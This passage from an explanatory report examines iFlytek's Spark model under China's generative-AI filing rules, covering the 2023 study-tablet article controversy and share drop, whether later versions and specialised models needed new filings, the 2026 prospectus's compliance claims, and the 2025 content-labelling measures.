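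Users alleged that the tablet had generated the text. If so, Spark probably produced it, since iFlytek had built Spark into the tablet. Liu Qingfeng told the Chinese outlet Cailianshe that a supplier had provided the content for trial. *IFLYTEK suffered from "censorship" and lost 12 billion yuan in one day* (Tongzhou Old Cat, 2023) reports that iFlytek staff also said a third party had introduced the article.

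iFlytek had an obvious reason to blame a supplier, but the details favour its version. The text was an article with a title, "Lin Xiangru", which Finet (2023), a Hong Kong financial news site, also gives. Lin was a statesman of ancient China. When a parent complained, customer service replied that the article had already passed review, and iFlytek later removed it permanently. A company can review and remove an article stored in a library. It can't do the same with a chatbot's answer, because the chatbot composes a new one each time. Spark therefore probably did not write the text. But nobody outside iFlytek has published evidence of where it came from, and the supplier, which remains unnamed, could have used a language model of its own. iFlytek has not said when the article first appeared on the tablet either.

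Liu said that iFlytek had taken the article down as soon as it found the problem and had punished both the supplier and its own staff. The company also began a systematic check of the tablet's content. Finet describes the punished partner as the firm responsible for content safety, so iFlytek may have outsourced the checking as well as the writing. Liu also promised stricter checks, using the content review that iFlytek had developed for its large model. Feng reports in *iFlytek experiences significant stock loss despite good news* that many parents were still dissatisfied.

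The shares closed at 46.70 yuan, down 9.97%, cutting the company's market value by about 12 billion yuan. Several reports also mention iFlytek's weak results as background. Its third-quarter report put net profit at 25.8 million yuan, 82% less than a year earlier, but investors had known this since the evening of 19 October. *iFlytek's Shares Drop After AI Firm's Third-Quarter Profit Sinks* (Shi, 2023) reported that the shares fell 5.1% the next day. They had recovered slightly by Monday's close.

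Investors may instead have been disappointed with Spark 3.0, since the shares had also dropped 8.6% the day after version 2.0 came out in August. The article is still the most likely trigger, because the shares plunged only in the afternoon, hours after Liu's presentation, as the story was spreading. If the article was the cause, it moved the shares about ten times as much as Spark's public opening had.

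### Does the episode bear on the filing?

If a supplier wrote the article and iFlytek only stored it on the tablet, the article has little legal bearing on Spark's compliance, because the general rules on online content and the protection of minors apply rather than the Interim Measures.

If Spark had written the text instead, iFlytek would have been responsible for it as its producer, and would have had to correct the model and report the matter. Still, one bad answer would not show that officials had been wrong to clear Spark, since even the later technical standard allows some bad answers.

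The episode shows that the filing may cover only a small part of a product. Liu's remedy implies that iFlytek had been checking the tablet's library less strictly than Spark's answers. A child could use both on the same screen, and a parent who had read in September that the authorities had approved Spark might have assumed the approval covered the reading material too.

None of these reports mentions any action by the CAC against iFlytek. In its February 2026 prospectus for a share sale, iFlytek states that neither it nor its important subsidiaries committed any major violation in the previous three years that seriously harmed investors or the public interest. That period includes October 2023. However, a warning or a small fine over the tablet would not contradict this statement.

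### New versions under an old filing

Spark 3.0 also raised a more direct question about the filing, because the public was now using a newer model than the one officials had cleared in the summer.

Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires a company to update its algorithm filing when the details change, and the older rules on recommendation algorithms allow ten working days for this. The 2018 rules on security assessments call for a new assessment if new technology substantially changes a service's capacity to sway or mobilise the public. Under the 2024 technical standard, a provider should also organise its own reassessment of the service after an important update or upgrade.

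None of these texts defines how large an upgrade must be to count as important, and none expressly requires a company to repeat the whole large-model filing for each new version. That leaves the company a good deal of discretion. Without it, a firm that releases several versions a year could hardly operate if each review took months.

iFlytek has released several major versions since then. Version 3.5 came out on 30 January 2024. iFlytek trained it on Feixing-1, a cluster of Chinese-made chips that it had built with Huawei, and describes it as the first model open to the whole public to be trained on Chinese hardware. X1, a model that reasons through a problem before answering, followed on 15 January 2025, with upgrades in April and July. The July upgrade extended it to more than 130 languages. This could make a new assessment much more laborious, because the national standard of 2025 requires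 test questions in each of them.

iFlytek describes both models at length in the prospectus but does not name a separate CAC filing for either. Most likely they come under Spark's original entry, since the register tracks families of models. It is also possible that iFlytek filed again for X1 and did not think this worth telling investors.

The company's specialised models are harder to place:

- **Education.** iFlytek bases this model on Spark and trains it further on teaching material for use in classrooms and on the study tablet. The prospectus does mention a filing (备案) for the project to upgrade it, but this is with the economic development bureau of Hefei's high-tech zone, which keeps a record of investment projects. It has nothing to do with the safety of the model's answers.
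- **Medicine.** In a draft listing document for Hong Kong, iFlytek's medical subsidiary states that it developed and launched the Spark medical model independently in 2023. In October of that year it also released Xiaoyi, an app that answers patients' questions about symptoms, medicines and test results. In its annual report for 2023, iFlytek cites a technical evaluation led by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology as evidence of the medical model's quality. An evaluation of this kind is not a CAC filing.

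Both models are open to the public, so the Interim Measures apply to them. If these products only made calls to Spark, the lighter registration described in Guangzhou's guidance might be enough. But iFlytek presents them as models with their own training, in which case each may need a full filing. Separate entries in the CAC's register would settle the matter.

### How iFlytek later described its compliance

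The main account of Spark in iFlytek's 2023 annual report focuses on performance and independence from American technology. Besides the state news agency's ranking, iFlytek cites the Chinese edition of *MIT Technology Review*, which called Spark China's "smartest" model, and a research institute under the State Council's Development Research Center, which rated it the best in the country overall. A separate passage covers Feixing-1 and iFlytek's work with Huawei. The official recognition cited in this account consists of tests and certificates from the state research academy, which companies can seek voluntarily.

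iFlytek mentions the CAC filing in a single sentence of its February 2026 prospectus, writing that Spark was among the first models open to the whole public to pass it. Press reports of the 2023 announcement had not named the regulator, and the prospectus still gives no date or filing number.

The sentence is part of iFlytek's case for spending 800 million yuan of the proceeds on the education model and the products that use it. iFlytek argues that teaching material has to meet higher ideological and safety requirements than other generated content, so a model for schools needs good data and Chinese-made computing. The filing supports this argument because it suggests that the state has already examined the underlying model, but it does not show that anyone has examined the education model built on it.

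The prospectus is also better evidence that Spark passed the filing than anything iFlytek announced in 2023, though it is still the company's own account. iFlytek's directors accept legal responsibility for the document's accuracy, and the securities firm that sponsored the sale declares that it has checked the contents, so a false claim about the filing would have been a serious risk.

In the same document's list of risks, iFlytek warns investors about unpaid bills, falling profits, dependence on Chinese chips and changes in industrial policy, but does not mention that Spark might produce illegal content or that the CAC might order a suspension. The omission is notable because the company's shares had lost a tenth of their value in a day over one article. However, the planned improvements to the tablet include stricter screening of its content.

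The episode does not seem to have put off customers or investors for long. The company reports that the tablet's sales by value doubled in 2024 and again in the first half of 2025. In April 2026, iFlytek sold 90.2 million new shares to 14 investors for 4 billion yuan, according to its notice in China Securities Journal (2026).

### From eleven models to about 700

Filings were no longer unusual by the time iFlytek mentioned its own in its prospectus. The number of filings grew from eleven in the first batch to 64 by December 2023, and passed 180 in August 2024. By January 2026, Beijing alone had more than 200 filed models, about 30% of the national total, which implies roughly 700 nationwide.

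The figures are not perfectly comparable, since some count models and others count services, but they clearly show that clearance became common. It set Spark apart from most of its competitors in September 2023, but by 2026 any serious provider of a public chatbot in China had to have it. This probably explains why iFlytek still emphasises that Spark was among the *first* to pass, which is the only part of the claim that most rivals can't match.

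### New duties for a filed service

A company that filed in 2023 also has more to do now. The biggest change for a service like Spark is a set of measures on labelling AI-generated content, which the CAC and three other bodies issued in March 2025 and which took effect on 1 September. They are much more specific than the deep synthesis provisions and require two kinds of label:

- **Visible labels** tell the audience that AI made the content. A generated picture needs a notice on the image. Generated audio needs a spoken notice or a distinctive sound pattern, which matters to a company that built its business on synthetic voices.
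- **Hidden labels** sit in the file's metadata, the technical information stored with it. They record that AI made the content, which provider's service produced it, and a reference number.

The measures also require social media platforms to check files for hidden labels and warn users about content that AI has made or probably made. App stores must ask developers whether an app generates content and, if it does, check their labelling documents. A user may ask for a file without the visible label, but the provider must first make clear that the user will be responsible for labelling it, and must keep a record of the request for at least six months.

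The measures also require providers to include material on their labelling when they go through an algorithm filing or a security assessment. Spark passed before this requirement existed, but it still has to label its output because the measures make no exception for models that the CAC cleared earlier.

A mandatory national standard sets out the technical details of the labels. That year's standard on security requirements is only recommended. iFlytek lists the labelling standard among more than 200 that it has led or helped to write.

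Fines for breaching the Interim Measures have also increased. The Measures rely on other laws for fines, including the Cybersecurity Law, so their own text did not have to change. China's legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, and the higher fines, including for companies that fail to stop the spread of banned content, took effect on 1 January 2026.
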